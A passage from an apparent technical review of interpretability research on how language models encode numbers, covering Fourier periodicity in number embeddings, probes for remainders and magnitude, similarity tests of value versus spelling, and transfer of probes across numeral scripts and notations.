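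This agreement between models doesn't show that any of them encodes the same number similarly in different notations, such as २७ and 27. The models could also agree because all of them learned mainly from English text and have a token for every Western numeral from 0 to 999. Štefánik and colleagues leave for later research the question of models trained mainly on Chinese or Japanese, languages that group large numbers by ten thousands.

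### Spikes without a usable code

A periodic pattern may also be much less informative than it looks. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, compared the patterns in number embeddings with what a probe can read from them. To find the patterns, they used the Fourier transform, which splits a sequence into waves. The power of the wave with period $T$ is

$$P(T) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\Big\lVert \sum_n e(n)\cos\tfrac{2\pi n}{T}\Big\rVert^2 + \Big\lVert \sum_n e(n)\sin\tfrac{2\pi n}{T}\Big\rVert^2\right)$$

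Here $e(n)$ is the embedding of the number $n$, $N$ is 1,000 and the sums run over every $n$ from 0 to 999. Each coordinate of the embedding gives a sequence of 1,000 values, and the transform measures how strongly these sequences rise and fall with each period. For example, a coordinate equal to 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones would have all its power at period 2. A period with much more power than its neighbours shows up as a spike.

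Fu and colleagues found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language system they examined. These included transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, models with other designs, and older word embeddings such as GloVe. The same spikes appeared in a list of how often each number occurs in the training text.

They then trained linear probes to read $n \bmod T$, the remainder when $n$ is divided by $T$, from the embedding. Their measure, Cohen's κ, corrects for guessing:

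$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T}$$

κ is 0% for chance accuracy and 100% for perfect accuracy. For $T$ = 10, a κ of 85% corresponds to an accuracy of about 87%.

The main comparison used models with about 300 million parameters, trained on the same 10 billion tokens of text. For remainders modulo 10, a transformer reached a κ of 85%, and Gated DeltaNet, a recent recurrent design, reached 78%. An LSTM, an older recurrent network, stayed at chance for every $T$, even though its spike at period 10 was larger than the transformer's.

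### Why a spike is not enough

Fu and colleagues prove that a spike is necessary but not sufficient for reading a remainder. For example, numbers can be sorted into ten classes by their last digit, which is their remainder after division by 10. The power at period 10 and its harmonics (waves that fit a whole number of times into ten steps) measures how far apart the average embeddings of the classes are. If that power is zero, the averages are identical, and a probe trained by logistic regression, as theirs is, learns nothing.

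According to their theorem, no linear probe can then beat chance, but this is slightly too strong. Suppose four even numbers have the embeddings 3, −1, −1 and −1, and four odd numbers have −3, 1, 1 and 1. Both averages are zero, but a linear probe that labels positive values odd and negative values even is right for six of the eight. The theorem holds for probes that depend on differences between averages, including those used in the experiments.

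The second half of the theorem explains the LSTM. A spike reflects only the class averages, while a probe also needs the members of each class to stay close together. Fu and colleagues construct an embedding with a single coordinate:

$$e(n) = A\,(n \bmod 10) + B\,\lfloor n/10 \rfloor$$

The second term counts the complete tens in $n$. Let $A$ be 5. If $B$ is 0.03, then 27 is at 35.06, 37 is at 35.09 and 28 is at 40.06, so numbers with the same last digit form tight clusters that a linear probe can separate. If $B$ is 50, then 27 is at 135, 28 is at 140 and 37 is at 185. The numbers are now in their usual order, so their last digits cycle from 0 to 9. A linear probe can cut this line into at most ten intervals, so its accuracy on 1,000 numbers can't exceed 10.9%. The class averages are equally far apart in both cases, so the power at period 10 and its harmonics is identical.

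The LSTM has a similar problem, because its embeddings of numbers that share a last digit vary so much that the classes overlap. Adding residual connections, which carry each layer's input forward alongside its output, raised κ from chance to 39% for modulo 10 and 85% for modulo 2.

The simplest example of spikes without a usable code is the raw frequency of numbers in text. People write round numbers such as 20 and 30 more often than 27 or 37, so the frequencies peak at regular intervals. An embedding that recorded only how common each number was would have spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10, but it would not distinguish a rare number ending in 7 from an equally rare one ending in 8. Spikes are therefore weak evidence that a model understands numbers. They would also be weak evidence of a code shared between scripts, because people presumably favour round numbers in Devanagari too.

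### What the model learns from text

To find out what makes remainders readable, Fu and colleagues trained the same transformer on the same text with some of its structure removed. In some versions they limited how much text the model could process at once or how many numbers could influence one another, and in others they replaced the numbers.

| Training condition | κ for modulo 10 |
|---|---|
| Original text | 85.4% |
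| At most eight numbers in view together | 77.2% |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0% |
| At most two numbers in view together | 53.0% |
| Context of eight tokens | 51.7% |
| One number in view at a time | 45.0% |
| Context of two tokens | 40.6% |
| Numbers replaced by sequences from other documents | 28.8% |
| Each number redrawn at random from overall frequencies | Chance |

The spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 appeared in every condition. Readable remainders depended on both the words around a number and the other numbers nearby, and neither alone matched the original. The last row shows that frequencies can produce the spikes without readable remainders.

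The model trained on the original text later learned six-digit and nine-digit addition faster than the one trained on randomly redrawn numbers. This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of readable remainders, because redrawing the numbers also removes everything else a model could learn about numbers from the text.

### The influence of decimal writing

Models can also acquire the code from arithmetic, depending on how the tokeniser divides the numbers. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on addition alone. With three-digit tokens, a long sum consists of smaller sums that wrap around at 1,000. If two matching tokens are 640 and 720, their sum is 1,360, so the model has to write 360 and carry 1. Each output token is therefore a remainder modulo 1,000. Because 1,000 is a multiple of 2, 5 and 10, that token also determines the remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10. Models trained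 on numbers of up to nine digits learned nearly perfect codes for all three.

When every number and answer fitted into a single token, no sum wrapped around. The embeddings then varied with the optimiser (the method for updating the model's weights) and the random starting point, and the remainders stayed unreadable. Because these sums were also shorter, Fu and colleagues ran a second comparison using only six-digit addition. The model with three-digit tokens learned the spikes and the readable remainders, while a model with a single token for most six-digit numbers learned neither. The second model may have failed partly because a vocabulary of six-digit tokens is up to a thousand times larger, so each token appears much less often in training.

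The periods also depend on the base. Models trained to add in base 15 learned remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15 instead of 2, 5 and 10, and models trained in base 16 learned none. Fu and colleagues suggest that a periodic code emerges when the base splits into factors with no common divisor, as 10 splits into 2 and 5. The model can then handle a remainder modulo 10 as two separate remainders, modulo 2 and modulo 5, but 16 cannot be split this way.

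Devanagari and Arabic-Indic numerals are decimal too, so a model with completely separate codes for 27 and २७ could still have periods of 2, 5 and 10 in both. Finding those periods in Devanagari would therefore show that the model had picked up base ten, not that it used one code for both scripts.

Remainders modulo 3, 7 and 9 test whether a model knows more about a number than its last digit shows. For example, 27 is divisible by 3 in any notation, but a reader of the decimal form has to add the 2 and the 7 to see this, and divisibility by 7 has no equally simple test. In the 300-million-parameter models, accuracy on all three remainders was close to chance, which suggests that these models encode decimal endings rather than divisibility in general.

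Larger models go further. The table gives κ for the embeddings of single-token numbers in three pretrained models.

| Model | Modulo 2 | Modulo 3 | Modulo 7 | Modulo 9 | Modulo 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 99.4% | −3.5% | −9.4% | −6.9% | 99.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 100.0% | 99.8% | −10.2% | 10.5% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) | 100.0% | 98.8% | 84.4% | 92.0% | 99.9% |

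DeepSeek-V3's embeddings contain arithmetic information that can't be read from a number's last decimal digit. Fu and colleagues tested seven other models on numbers up to 999,999, which take several tokens, and recovered remainders modulo 7 no better than chance in any of them. They did not test DeepSeek-V3.

### Adding months in base 10

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. Since months repeat every 12, a model could instead use a period of 12 rather than 10, and move half a turn around a circle of months.

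They showed this by patching, which here means copying the relevant part of the hidden state from one task into another. When they patched from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Patching from a question about months into an addition made the model output the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases. Questions whose answer was March produced 3 or 15 depending on the sum in the question, so the model had not yet reduced the sum to a month.

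The model represented the sum with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, but not 12. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for these periods on ordinary addition, then used them to alter the sum in questions about months, weekdays and hours. The model's answers moved towards the month, day or hour that matched the new sum. Feucht and colleagues had to amplify the change tenfold, which suggests that other parts of the hidden state also influence the answer.

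In layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total, account for most of the layer's contribution to addition. Switching them off cut addition accuracy from 95% to 24%, whereas switching off all the layer's other neurons cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups, one for each period. Two of the neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. Without those two, the model assigned more probability to neighbouring answers, as expected from a circle that separates 27 from 28.

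### Replacing one digit of an answer

*Modular Arithmetic* gives evidence that models also compute the digits of an answer separately. The researchers looked for neurons whose activity depended on the sum at one digit position, such as 7 + 1 in the units of 347 + 231. They then replaced that activity with the same neurons' activity from a different addition. For instance, if the units neurons are given their activity from 261 + 512 = 773, the answer to 347 + 231 should change from 578 to 573.

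In Llama 3 8B, the intervention changed the answer to exactly the intended number in 51% of cases for the units digit, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In the larger Llama 3 70B, the rates were 24%, 15% and 33.5%. These rates are somewhat inflated because each comes from the selection of neurons that worked best for that digit. But when the intervention changed the answer, it usually left the other two digits unchanged.

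Carries seem to have a different source from the units digit. When the replacement units came from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 carries 1 into the tens, the model was more likely to answer 572, which has the new units digit but not the carry, than 582.

The groups for each digit are much larger than Feucht and colleagues' set of 28, and include around 60% of the neurons in a typical layer. These groups were selected for responding to a digit, whereas Feucht and colleagues selected neurons that write to the sum, and many neurons may respond to a digit without contributing much. The periods also don't match the digit positions exactly. A circle with period 10 depends only on the units digit, but one with period 20 also depends on whether the tens digit is odd. The evidence supports a decimal code more firmly than a code with one independent part for each digit.

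### Decimal patterns in mistakes

If a model tracks whether a digit is odd or even separately from its exact value, its wrong digits might still be correctly odd or even. For 23 × 47 = 1,081, such a model would be more likely to answer 1,061 than 1,071, because 6 is even like the correct 8. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) found this pattern in multiplication by Qwen3.5-2B, where 92.7% of the 3,542 wrong tens digits were correctly odd or even, compared with about 44% by chance.

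The pattern was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 E2B. Yet Fu and colleagues could read whether a number was odd or even from Llama 3.2 3B's embeddings with perfect accuracy. So a distinction that can be read from the embeddings won't necessarily produce a matching pattern in the answers. Llama got only a quarter of the products right, though, and may often have been guessing.

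Counting produces another decimal pattern. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked models to count long rows of identical items. On rows longer than Gemini 3.7 Flash can usually count correctly, 32 of its 47 errors were exactly 100 too low. When it had to answer in English words, 31 of 62 errors were also exactly 100 too low, so the mistake doesn't arise only when the model writes the final digits. However, Gemini reasons before answering and may have lost the hundred in that reasoning.

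Dai and Fan also show that a number that a probe can read from a model's hidden state may have no effect on the answer. In six open models, a linear probe could recover the count from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, but changing the count along the probe's direction there almost never changed the answer.

### English number words

The only other notation in these studies is English number words. Levy and Geva applied digit probes trained on Western numerals in Llama 3 8B to the words from "zero" to "fifty". At the best layer, the probes decoded 68.6% of the words correctly. Because the probes were not trained on words, this is evidence that the two notations share part of a code. But English number words from "twenty-one" upwards mostly name the decimal digits in order, and the model has often seen both notations in English text.

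Experiments by Feucht and colleagues support the same conclusion. The same neurons compute the sums in their questions about months, which use words such as "six", and in their additions, which use digits. This shows that the model has a shared format for the result of an addition, though it could still begin with different codes for "six" and 6.

Štefánik and colleagues trained their sinusoidal probe on nine of the words from "one" to "ten" and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each word. It typically got five to eight of the ten right. This suggests that number words also have a wave-like code, but it doesn't show that they share one with digits, because the probe was trained only on words. None of these studies ran the equivalent of Levy and Geva's test for scripts, which would be to train a probe on numerals like 27 and apply it to numerals like २७.

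## Similarity tests: numerical value against spelling

A similarity test measures which numbers a model treats as alike. It is more open-ended than a probe, which looks for a feature the researcher has chosen in advance, such as a number's last digit. Researchers either ask the model to rate how similar two numbers are or measure how close their hidden states are. They then check whether the results follow the numbers' values or their spelling (the characters in the numerals).

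### Edit distance and log distance

The usual measure of spelling similarity is edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance. It is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. One substitution turns 200 into 100, so their edit distance is 1.

For value, Marjieh and colleagues use a log distance, which depends on the ratio between two numbers instead of the gap between them:

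$$d_{\log}(x,y) = 1 - \exp\left(-\left|\log(x+\epsilon) - \log(y+\epsilon)\right|\right)$$

The constant $\epsilon$ is 0.0001 and is included only because zero has no logarithm. For positive whole numbers, the distance is almost exactly 1 minus the ratio of the smaller number to the larger.

The two measures often give different results. By spelling, 331 is closer to 231 than to 357, because changing it to 231 takes one substitution and changing it to 357 takes two. By value, 331 is closer to 357. As a proportion of the larger number, the difference is 1 − 331/357 = 0.07 for 357 and 1 − 231/331 = 0.30 for 231.

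### Asking models for ratings

Marjieh and colleagues asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, Mixtral 8x22B and two sizes of Llama 3.1. The researchers chose this range so that every number would be a single token, to keep tokenisation out of the comparison. Mixtral probably splits numbers with more than one digit, however, since Mistral 7B, from the same company, uses one token per digit.

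They repeated the test with each number written inside int() or str(), for example int(331) or str(331), which programmers use to mark a value as a whole number or as text. The table gives the share of the variation in the ratings that each distance explains, averaged over the six models.

| Prompt | Log distance alone | Edit distance alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain numbers | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.73 |
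| Marked int() | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| Marked str() | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.62 |

The separate shares add up to more than the combined share because numbers close in value often have digits in common. For plain numbers, adding edit distance to log distance raised the explained share from 0.61 to 0.73. Compared with that gain, the gain was smaller with int() and almost twice as large with str(). Neither int() nor str() removed the influence of value or spelling, and value explained more even when the prompt marked the numbers as text.

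A rating that follows spelling isn't necessarily a mistake, because the prompt asked how similar the numbers were without saying in what respect, and 331 and 231 do look alike. When the researchers instead asked GPT-4o how close the numbers were, its ratings depended more on numerical value, though spelling still affected them slightly.

They therefore added a task with a right answer, set in a laboratory. For example, the task calls for a compound at 785 parts per million, and the model has to choose the more similar of two test tubes, one at 685 and one at 791. The wrong tube's number always differs from the target in a single digit. With three-digit numbers, Llama 3.1 8B chose the wrong tube 36.9% of the time, Llama 3.1 70B 11.4% and GPT-4o 0.02%. With five-digit numbers, the rates were 47.0%, 19.0% and 0.41%. The 47.0% for Llama 3.1 8B is close to the 50% expected from guessing, so it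 may reflect confusion as much as a preference for similar spelling.

The ratings did not predict these errors well. For plain numbers, edit distance alone explained 36% of the variation in GPT-4o's ratings and only 11% in Llama 70B's. Yet GPT-4o almost never chose the wrong tube, while Llama 70B did so in more than one case in ten. GPT-4o's answers seem to depend heavily on spelling when the question is vague, but on value when the task requires it.

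### The same values in base 4 and base 8

In base 4, the numbers 331, 231 and 357 are written 11023, 3213 and 11211. It takes four edits to turn 11023 into 3213 and three to turn it into 11211, so 357 is now nearer to 331 than 231 is, by spelling as well as by value. The numbers 231 and 999, written 3213 and 33213, are only one edit apart. A model that compared values would give each pair the same similarity rating in every base.

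Marjieh and colleagues repeated the ratings in bases 4 and 8 with GPT-4o and both Llama models, naming the base in the prompt.

| Model | Base | Log distance alone | Edit distance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10 | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 0.30 | 0.43 |

For Llama 70B, value explained about seven times as much as spelling in base 10, but slightly less than spelling in base 4. For GPT-4o, value also explained more than spelling in base 10 and less in base 4. In base 8, spelling again had a significant effect in all three models, and in Llama 70B and GPT-4o its effect relative to value was larger than in base 10.

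The ratings clearly depended on the notation, but the size of the shift is hard to interpret, partly because edit distance carries more information about numerical size in base 4. The edit distance between two numerals is at least the difference in their lengths. About a quarter of the numbers below 1,000 have fewer than the maximum five digits in base 4, whereas only a tenth have fewer than the maximum three in base 10. Ratings based purely on size would therefore correlate more strongly with edit distance in base 4.

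The models may also have misread the numerals. The prompt required them to reply with only the rating, so they could not write out a conversion first. A model that read 3213 as three thousand two hundred and thirteen would still be comparing values, but the wrong ones, and the regression has no term for this error.

### Distances between hidden states

To see whether the mixture also appears inside a model, Marjieh and colleagues trained two linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B, one for log distance and one for edit distance. The log-distance probe had a correlation of 0.92 with log distance and 0.39 with edit distance. Some overlap is unavoidable because the two distances have a correlation of 0.27 with each other. The edit-distance probe mixed them much more, with correlations of 0.65 with edit distance and 0.53 with log distance. Both probes read the last token of the prompt, where the model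 is about to give its rating, so they describe how the model compares two numbers, which may differ from how it represents each one.

In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Jon-Paul Cacioli put each of 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 into separate neutral sentences, such as "The number 50 is a quantity", and measured the distance between the hidden states for every pair of numbers. Cacioli then used representational similarity analysis, which ranks the pairs by distance and compares that ranking with the one a theory predicts. In the best layers of Llama 3 8B, the ranking correlated at 0.93–0.96 with the difference between the numbers' logarithms, compared with 0.51–0.69 for the plain difference. Logarithmic distance accounted for 55–63% of the variation on its own, and the difference in digit count for 8–15%.

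Cacioli presents this as evidence that the pattern doesn't come from spelling, but digit count is a very coarse measure of spelling. 231 and 357 count as equally close to 331, because all three numbers have three digits. The study didn't test edit distance. Its choice of numbers also favours value as the explanation, since they span a wide range of sizes and only six of the 26 have three digits. In Marjieh and colleagues' set, 90% of the numbers have three digits, so many pairs are similar in size and differ mainly in their digits.

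Cacioli found a clearer effect of notation in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*. Using the numbers from 4 to 20, he predicted the distances between hidden states first from logarithmic distance alone, then with a fixed jump added whenever the two numbers were on opposite sides of 10. Adding the jump improved the fit in all six models, at every layer in the main analysis. On average, it explained a further 5–27% of the variation, depending on the model. A jump at 100 improved the fit 4 to 13 times as much as the one at 10. A jump at 15 did not improve the fit, and one at 150 improved it only slightly.

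Llama 3 shows the jump at 10 even though it has a single token for each of these numbers, so the jump doesn't require a change in the number of tokens. Llama must have learned from its training text to separate one-digit numbers from two-digit ones. But digit count may not be the only cause, especially at 100. Percentages usually stop at 100, so numbers on either side of it tend to appear in different contexts. The comparison with 150 doesn't test for this.

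Chinese numerals could help separate the explanations. In the multiplicative system, 9 and 10 are one character each (九 and 十), while 99 is three (九十九) and 100 is two (一百). If the jumps follow the length of the numeral, they should move or change size in Chinese. If they stay at 10 and 100, the cause is more likely to be how people use these numbers, or a decimal code that the notations share. Devanagari wouldn't help, since its numerals gain a digit at the same values as Western ones.

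Neither pattern necessarily affects the model's answers. Cacioli shifted Llama's hidden states along the direction that tracks size while the model was choosing the larger of two quantities. At layer 5, this changed the model's choice about four times as much as a random shift did. At layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, it had only 1.2 times the effect of a random shift. A shift along the direction that separates numbers below 10 from the rest had an effect about 35 times as large at layer 5 as at layer 16.

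The Weber's-law study also reports that Mistral 7B had the logarithmic pattern but did no better than chance at choosing the larger of two numerals, such as 47 and 83. The prompt probably caused this failure, because Mistral got at least 97% of such comparisons right elsewhere in the same study and at least 99.9% in the study of digit boundaries.

### Embedding models

Spelling more strongly influences embedding models, which turn a text into one list of numbers so that software can search or group texts by meaning. In *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, Opitz and Michail (2026) tested 24 of these models on 50 random whole numbers and 50 random decimals between −1,000 and 1,000. For each pair of numbers, they compared the cosine similarity with the edit distance and with the plain difference in value.

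Similarity followed spelling more closely than value in 19 of the 24 models, and in all 24 for pairs of whole numbers alone. Google's EmbeddingGemma was the most extreme case. Over all pairs, its similarity scores had a rank correlation of 0.52 with spelling and 0.03 with value. Newer and larger models were not consistently better.

The test probably exaggerates the contrast. The numbers 900 and −900 are one edit apart but almost as far apart in value as the range allows, so including negative numbers makes the two measures differ more. The plain difference may also be the wrong measure of distance in value. When Marjieh and colleagues used it instead of log distance, the share of variation that value and spelling together explained fell from 0.73 to 0.57.

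Opitz and Michail also checked whether these models contain better information about numerical value than cosine similarity shows. Using phrases such as "5 meters", they trained a linear model to give more weight to the useful parts of each embedding. The average rank correlation with the true distances rose only from 0.33 to 0.36.

### Why the results differ

These findings are compatible because the similarity between two numbers in a model isn't fixed. A hidden state contains many features at once, and its similarity to another state depends on which features vary most at that layer, in that prompt and across that set of numbers. In neutral sentences with numbers from 1 to 1,000, numerical size varies most. When most of the numbers have three digits, shared digits matter more. An embedding model learns to place similar texts together, a task that seldom depends on exact quantities.

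Edit distance is also ambiguous, because a model can represent 331 and 231 similarly without comparing strings. The two numbers share their tens and units digits, so a decimal-digit code would place them close together, as would the periodic codes found in many models. An apparent effect of spelling could come from the characters or from a numerical code organised by decimal digits. A second script can help separate these possibilities, which is hard to do with Western numerals alone.

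### What the method predicts for १७२९

The numerals 1729 and १७२९ have a log distance of 0 and an edit distance of 4, the maximum for two four-character strings. Their representations should therefore be as similar as possible if similarity depends on value, and as different as possible if it depends on spelling. Nobody seems to have published a similarity test of digits in two scripts. Reddy and colleagues measured accuracy on such numerals, not similarity.

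Asking a model to rate this one pair would reveal little. Large models can translate most Devanagari numerals, so a model could recognise १७२९ as 1729 and give a similarity of 1 however it represents numbers internally. Pairs with different values would be more informative. The table compares 331 with २३१ (231) and ३५७ (357).

| Measure | 331 and २३१ | 331 and ३५७ | Nearer to 331 |
|---|---|---|---|
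| Edit distance between the characters | 3 | 3 | Neither |
| Edit distance after converting the digits | 1 | 2 | २३१ |
| Log distance | 0.30 | 0.07 | ३५७ |

If a model treated २३१ as nearer, it would be matching digits across scripts, as the pivot and shared-digit accounts predict. If it treated ३५७ as nearer, that would be evidence for a shared magnitude code. If it showed no preference, it might have separate codes, or it might have failed to read the Devanagari numerals.

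A test on hidden states would have to allow for whatever all Devanagari numerals have in common, which could make every one of them unlike every Western numeral. One way is to check whether 1729 is closer to १७२९ than to other Devanagari numerals. Wu and colleagues made a similar comparison with English number words. They found that "5+3" was most similar to "five plus three", and more similar to expressions with the same value, such as "two plus six", than to those with other values. This doesn't prove that the model had worked out both sums, because expressions with equal values also tend to contain numbers of similar size.

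The advantage of exact translations was largest in the early-middle layers and fell almost to zero in later layers. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Hindi and Arabic text, where the hidden states for native script and Latin letters separate mainly in the later layers. A test of १७२९ should therefore include the middle layers.

Some findings also give reason to expect low similarity. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) concludes that models process the same language in different scripts through separate subspaces, even when they handle both scripts almost equally well. In the Weber's-law study, hidden states for equal quantities in different units, such as "120 seconds" and "2 minutes", were less alike than those for different quantities in the same unit. Opitz and Michail found that even "nine" and 9 matched poorly in one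 of the Qwen embedding models.

The result of a similarity test may depend on the model. *Hyperpolyglot LLMs* (2023) examined the 50 nearest neighbours of each token's embedding in two multilingual models. The neighbours came from an average of 1.64 Unicode categories in XLM-R-XL and 7.61 in mT5-XL, where the categories mostly correspond to writing systems. The embedding of a Devanagari ७ could therefore be close to that of 7 in mT5-XL but far from it in XLM-R-XL.

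Two scripts could arrange their numbers in the same way even if the representations of १७२९ and 1729 are far apart. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) compares the digits 1 to 9 with their English names in models including BERT and Qwen2.5-Math. Digits and words occupied different regions of the hidden-state space but had nearly parallel layouts. The evidence comes mainly from two-dimensional maps, which can distort distances. The paper's main statistical tests compare the same digits across tasks such as counting and addition, rather than digits with words.

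Representational similarity analysis compares two sets of number representations using only the distances within each set. Štefánik and colleagues could therefore use it to compare number embeddings from different models, which have no coordinates in common. But for the same reason, it cannot detect whether two notations share a code. A model that encoded Western and Devanagari numerals along perpendicular directions would still get a perfect score if the distances within each script were identical.

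In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) found a milder version of this in Gemma 4 12B, a model that accepts both text and images. They identified the directions in its hidden states that control the answer to a sum, separately for sums in text and sums in images. When they used one format's directions to change answers in the other, the effect was only 53.2% as large as with the other format's own directions. After they rotated and rescaled the changes to fit the other format, the figure rose to 91.4%. The model therefore arranges numbers in much the same way for both formats, but along different directions.

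## Probes that read numbers across notations

A pooled probe, trained on two notations together, can read both even if the model encodes them separately, but a transfer probe, trained on one and tested on the other, can't. Suppose a toy model stores the logarithm of a number on a different axis for each notation. The number 1,000, whose base-10 logarithm is 3, then has the state (3, 0) in notation A and (0, 3) in notation B. A pooled probe with the weights (1, 1) reads both correctly. A probe trained on A by ridge regression, the usual method, gets the smallest weights that fit, (1, 0), so it outputs a logarithm of 0 for every numeral in B and reads them all as 1.

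A transfer probe can also fail when the notations do share a code. If a third axis holds the logarithm in both notations, 1,000 becomes (3, 0, 3) in A and (0, 3, 3) in B. Ridge regression on A splits the weight between the two axes that hold the logarithm, giving (½, 0, ½). In B, this probe returns half the true logarithm and reads one million as 1,000. Training on more notations moves weight towards the shared axis, because that axis is useful in all of them. If $k$ training notations each have their own axis as well as the shared one, the shared axis gets a weight of $k/(k+1)$. A probe trained on nine notations would return 90% of the true logarithm in a tenth notation.

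### Number words, then numerals

Multilingual work on number probes started with number words. Johnson, Mak and colleagues (2020), in *Probing for Multilingual Numerical Understanding in Transformer-Based Language Models*, tested multilingual versions of three early models (BERT, DistilBERT and XLM) on English, Danish, French and Japanese number words up to 1,000. They trained small classifiers on the models' representations to separate proper number words from jumbled ones, such as "two hundred three and fifty", and to pick the larger of two numbers. The classifiers beat chance on the first task, sometimes with perfect accuracy, but mostly did poorly on the second.

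Johnson and colleagues don't report training a classifier on one language and testing it on another, so their results don't show whether "thirty" and the Japanese 三十 share a representation. They also left out digits so that a model couldn't solve the tasks by mapping words to numerals, but a test of independence from notation has to examine that mapping.

In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) gave Llama 2 and Mistral 7B addition problems in Western numerals, using numbers of two to ten digits. They trained ridge probes to predict each number's logarithm from the hidden state at its last digit. The predictions correlated closely with the true values in every layer. In the first layer of Llama 2 7B, the predictions were similar for all numbers of the same length, so the probe was mostly detecting length. By layer 10, the predictions followed the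 values much more closely. Nonlinear probes did no better than linear ones.

High correlations are easy to get with numbers like these. R², the usual score for such probes, is the share of the variation in the true values that the readings explain. If the numbers are spread evenly within each length, a probe that detected only the number of digits could reach an R² of about 0.99, because most of the variation in the logarithms is between lengths. But in every layer, fewer than half of the probes' readings were within 1% of the true number. Štefánik and colleagues later recovered exact numbers much more often with their sinusoidal probes.

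A model may not calculate with the value that a probe can read from it. Zhu and colleagues found that the state at the 7 in 5678 contains the value read so far, 567. They then replaced that state in Mistral with the state at the same position in 9999. The model gave 5678 + 1234 as 6932, as if only the 7 had become a 9. If it had added with the value read so far, the sum should have been much larger. For this sum, the model seems to have used the separate digits.

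The value the probe read did have some influence on Mistral's answer. When the researchers shifted the states in layers 14 to 19 along the probe's direction for the answer, Mistral gave a larger answer in 73% of cases. But they counted any larger answer as a success, so the result shows that the direction affects the answer's size, but not that it sets a particular number.

### Decimal and scientific notation

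Yuchi and colleagues ran the most direct test of probes across two notations. They made 11,200 pairs of numbers with two to nine digits and wrote one number of each pair in scientific notation, as in 5.7 × 10² and 580. They trained ridge probes on the last token of each numeral, in every layer of seven open models with 7–8 billion parameters.

For Mistral 7B, a pooled probe reached an R² above 0.998 on numerals left out of its training, with a median error of about 2.3%. On numbers from real scientific papers, the R² was 0.51 and the median error was 19%. The researchers attribute much of the difference to the fixed wording of the artificial prompts, which a probe can adapt to.

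The reported transfer results are for Mistral only. A probe trained on ordinary numerals had an R² of 0.56 on numerals in scientific notation, and a probe trained on scientific notation had an R² of 0.34 on ordinary numerals. As in the toy model, the pooled probe could succeed even if the model used two separate codes, and transfer could be weak even if the model had a shared code that the probes only partly used.

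The second possibility is quite plausible because the two kinds of numeral allow different shortcuts. A scientific numeral ends with its exponent, which alone determines how many digits the number has. A probe trained only on scientific numerals could reach an R² of about 0.99 by reading that one character. This shortcut would fail on 580, where the last digit carries almost no information about size.

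The choice of layer may also have lowered the scores. Yuchi and colleagues chose the layer for each probe by how well the probe worked on the notation it was trained on, but probes at that layer may transfer poorly to other notations. *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found a large gap between the best layer for training performance and the best layer for transfer in probes that predict how hard a problem is. In Llama 3.1 8B, these probes worked best within one language at around layer 30 on average, but transferred best between languages at around layer 16.

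### How a constant offset lowers the score

A transfer probe can get every ratio between numbers right and still have a low R². Suppose the hidden state for a number $n$ in notation $s$ is

$$h_s(n) = (\log n)\,u + m_s$$

where $u$ is a direction that all notations share and $m_s$ is a marker that is the same for every numeral in that notation. A probe trained on $s$ absorbs the marker into its constant term. When it reads another notation $t$, the marker changes, and all its readings shift by the same amount:

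$$b = w \cdot (m_t - m_s)$$

Here $w$ is the probe's list of weights. The marker never varies in the training data, so the probe cannot learn from that data to ignore it.

R² compares the probe's errors with the spread of the true values:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

In this formula, $y_i$ is the true logarithm, $\hat{y}_i$ is the reading and $\bar{y}$ is the average of the true values. If every reading is off by the same amount $b$, then $R^2 = 1 - b^2/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true values.

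For numbers of two to nine digits, with each length equally common, $\sigma$ is about 2.3 powers of ten. An R² of 0.56 would then correspond to a constant offset of about 1.5 powers of ten, with every reading too high, or every reading too low, by a factor of roughly 34. An R² of 0.34 would correspond to a factor of roughly 75. A probe with either of these large errors would still put all the numbers in the right order. The toy probe that returned half the true logarithm would have an even lower R², about −0.5, although its readings correlate perfectly with the true logarithms.

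It isn't clear whether an offset could have affected the published figures. Yuchi and colleagues note that R² equals the squared correlation for linear regression, which is true for the data used to fit the probe but not generally for new data. If they calculated the transfer scores as squared correlations, neither an offset nor a uniform change of scale can have lowered them. In that case, the correlations would be about 0.75 and 0.58, and the errors would have to be scatter or curvature.

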